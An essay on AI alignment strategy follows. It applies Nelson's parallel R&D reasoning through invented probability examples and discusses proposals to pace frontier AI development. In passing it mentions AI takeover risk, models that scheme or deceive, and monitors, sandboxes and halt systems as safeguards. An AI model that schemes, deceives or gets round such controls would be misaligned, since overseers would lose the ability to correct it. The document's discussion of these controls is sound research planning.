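Richard Nelson studied a similar choice in weapons development in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), a memorandum for the research organisation RAND, and in a 1961 article that built on it. In the strategy he described, a manager starts several approaches, lets each team work for a while at modest cost, and then compares what they have learned. The manager then funds the best approach to completion and drops the others, accepting the early spending on them in return for a better choice.

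Nelson thought the US Air Force should develop several approaches in parallel when it sought a large technical advance, did not know which approach was best, and could build prototypes for much less than the complete system. The early work also had to reduce the uncertainty substantially.

The time saved by starting several approaches and then choosing one depends on how well early work predicts how long each will take. Suppose that four approaches would each take ten years on average, and that their actual times are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If early work revealed exactly how long each would take, the manager could choose the fastest, which would take about 6.9 years on average, saving 3.1 years. If the early evidence had a correlation of only 0.3 with the actual times, choosing the approach that looked fastest would save about 0.9 years.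 With no correlation, it would save nothing, and the manager would have paid for three extra teams.

*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that more approaches are worth funding when the benefits are larger and each approach is less likely to succeed. For example, if each approach independently has a 10% chance of success, adding a fifth raises the chance that at least one works by 6.6 percentage points, compared with only about 0.1 points if each has an 80% chance.

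Alignment meets several of these conditions. The advance people want is large, and experiments on small models cost little compared with training a leading one. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, and Resolution is pursuing several approaches for much the same reason.

Early results are much weaker evidence in alignment, because a method that does well on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Nelson was also writing about different ways to reach an agreed objective. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes all led to material for a bomb, so its managers could compare the plants by what they produced. Alignment researchers may disagree about the objective. One team might try to stop models from scheming while another tries to make debate reward honesty, and a good result for one team would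 not show that the other had chosen the wrong approach.

### Four formulations and one budget

A calculation with invented numbers shows why uncertainty about the objective matters. Suppose researchers have four formulations of the alignment problem and exactly one is right, meaning that meeting its specification would make very capable systems safe. Their chances of being right are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

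If the director puts everyone on the formulation most likely to be right, the team has a 0.8 chance of meeting its specification by the deadline. If each formulation gets a quarter of the effort, each team has a 0.35 chance of meeting its own. These chances are the same whether or not the formulation is right.

If the director concentrates effort on the most likely formulation, the chance of solving the real problem is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32, because the formulation has a 0.4 chance of being right and a 0.8 chance of being solved. If the director spreads the effort, some team is working on the right formulation and has a 0.35 chance of solving it, so spreading is slightly better. Concentrating would be better if the most likely formulation had more than about a 0.44 chance (0.35/0.8) of being right.

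Spreading effort is the better choice here only if developers can use all the results together. A monitor and a sandbox can protect the same system, but two ways of training a model may be incompatible. Suppose developers can use only one result, and they choose the one for the most likely formulation that any team has solved. If the teams succeed or fail independently, spreading's probability of success falls to about 0.25, which is lower than concentration's.

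The director could also split the staff between the two most likely formulations. If half of the effort gives a 0.58 chance of meeting a specification, the chance of success is 0.7 × 0.58, or 0.41. When all the results can be used together, this split is better than putting everyone on one formulation or spreading them over four.

Concentrating effort also creates a risk, with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, that the program meets a wrong specification. It would then have achieved its stated goal, but the systems would still be unsafe. Meeting the specification would not be evidence that it was the right one, because in this example wrong specifications are just as easy to meet.

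If effort is spread, the chance that at least one team meets a wrong specification while nobody meets the right one is about 0.47, almost the same as under concentration. But a director who had results on two formulations out of four would have an obvious reason not to announce that the problem was solved. After a concentrated program met its only specification, people would have no unfinished project to remind them that it might be the wrong one.

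Nelson's method would do better still if early work could show which formulation was right. Suppose the director spends a quarter of the effort on identifying the right formulation, then puts the rest into one formulation, with a 0.7 chance of meeting its specification. This plan beats spreading the effort over all four if the early work raises the chance of picking the right one from 0.4 to more than 0.5. To beat the compromise, that chance would have to rise to about 0.58. These are modest improvements, but researchers would need evidence that distinguishes the formulations, and more work on each separately may not provide any.

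### What a shorter deadline changes

A shorter deadline makes every plan less likely to succeed, but it can do so in different ways. Here are two invented possibilities beside the original numbers:

| Situation | Chance that full effort meets one specification | Chance that a quarter of the effort does | Concentration solves the real problem | Spreading does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original deadline | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
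| Shorter deadline, extra staff help a lot | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shorter deadline, extra staff add little | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.048 | 0.10 |

Concentration is twice as good as spreading if extra staff help a lot, and about half as good if they add little. In general, concentration is better when the leading formulation's chance of being right is greater than the chance of success with a quarter of the effort divided by the chance with full effort. That ratio is about 0.44 with the original deadline, 0.2 when extra staff help a lot, and 0.83 when they add little.

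This rule does not include the length of the deadline, so a short deadline favours concentration only if it puts small teams at a greater disadvantage to a large one. This can happen when the amount of work is known and can be divided among people. If a factory takes 1,000 builders one year to build, 250 builders will finish only a quarter of it in the same time, and a quarter of a factory is unusable. A large team has much less of an advantage when the work has to be done in sequence.

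Supporters and critics of a crash program need to settle whether adding researchers speeds up the work. Soares doubted that it does, while Aschenbrenner largely assumed it. The answer probably differs between parts of the field. A developer with four times as many engineers could build and test monitors much faster, but might not develop a theory of honesty any sooner.

Automated researchers may change the calculation. If AI agents could supply the full amount of effort for all four formulations, the probability of success would be 0.8 and the director would not have to choose between them. But so far the agents have done best on problems for which someone has already defined a score.

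The other disputed fact is how likely the leading formulation is to be right. Christiano's doubt about current approaches does not settle this, because an approach can fail even if its formulation is right. For instance, a formulation with a 0.6 chance of being right and a 0.8 chance of being completed would succeed with probability 0.48. Those odds are worse than even, but concentrating effort would still be the better choice under the original deadline. Researchers from different schools would also give the same formulation very different chances of being right, and a director would have to decide whose estimate to use.

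### Moving the deadline

Some of the people with the shortest forecasts want more time rather than a faster program. Lifland and colleagues say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Ideally, they would like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more generally that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity will be killed or disempowered unless developers hold back to give alignment research more time.

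Christiano would start with security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would take at least months and possibly six to twelve. Otherwise, if a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and race ahead. On this view, better security would make it possible to gain research time later, when it may matter most.

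In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then limits that democratic countries agree on, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment.

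Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for a law that includes "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, though he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait could grow over time, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

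Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate and wants development to stop. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total roughly a year to eighteen months, close to what Amodei said in September would make a large difference.

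The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases. Anthropic's wait applies only to using the new model for research on improving capabilities, so people and older models could continue that research in the meantime. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and an experiment.

### What the extra time would be for

Amodei thinks that slowing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers far more to study, which is a good reason to think that time is worth more now. But theorists could have used the time earlier, since their work did not depend on having a capable model.

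Having something to study is not the same as having a target. Take the shorter deadline on which extra staff help a lot, and suppose that a slowdown restores the original one:

- If everyone already knows which formulation is right, full effort on it goes from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.30.
- If nobody knows, and the director spreads the effort, the probability goes from 0.10 to 0.35, a gain of 0.25.
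- If nobody knows, and the director concentrates on the likeliest formulation, it goes from 0.20 to 0.32, a gain of 0.12.

So added time helps most when the target is clear, and least when a director has already committed everyone to a doubtful one. However long that director has, the probability of success can't exceed 0.4, the chance that the chosen formulation is right. But if researchers could also use the added time to find out which formulation is right, and still have time for full effort on it, the probability would rise from 0.20 to 0.8, which is more than any amount of extra work on the original formulation could achieve.

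The length of the wait matters too. In 14 days, automated researchers could make seven successive 48-hour attempts to reduce a failure that already has benchmarks, and a security team could test whether its monitors and halt system still work on the new model. Nobody knows how long it would take to discover whether "no scheming" is the right target for a superintelligence, but two weeks after each new model is unlikely to be enough. A longer slowdown might be enough if funders did not use it for whatever work produced visible results soonest.

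Lawmakers don't need to define alignment to require a wait of a fixed number of days, and inspectors need only check the dates. In his September essay, Amodei asks for more. Companies would take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The evaluators could check safeguards with tests much like those that already exist, but to confirm that a company had spent long enough on alignment, they would first have to agree on what alignment was supposed to achieve.
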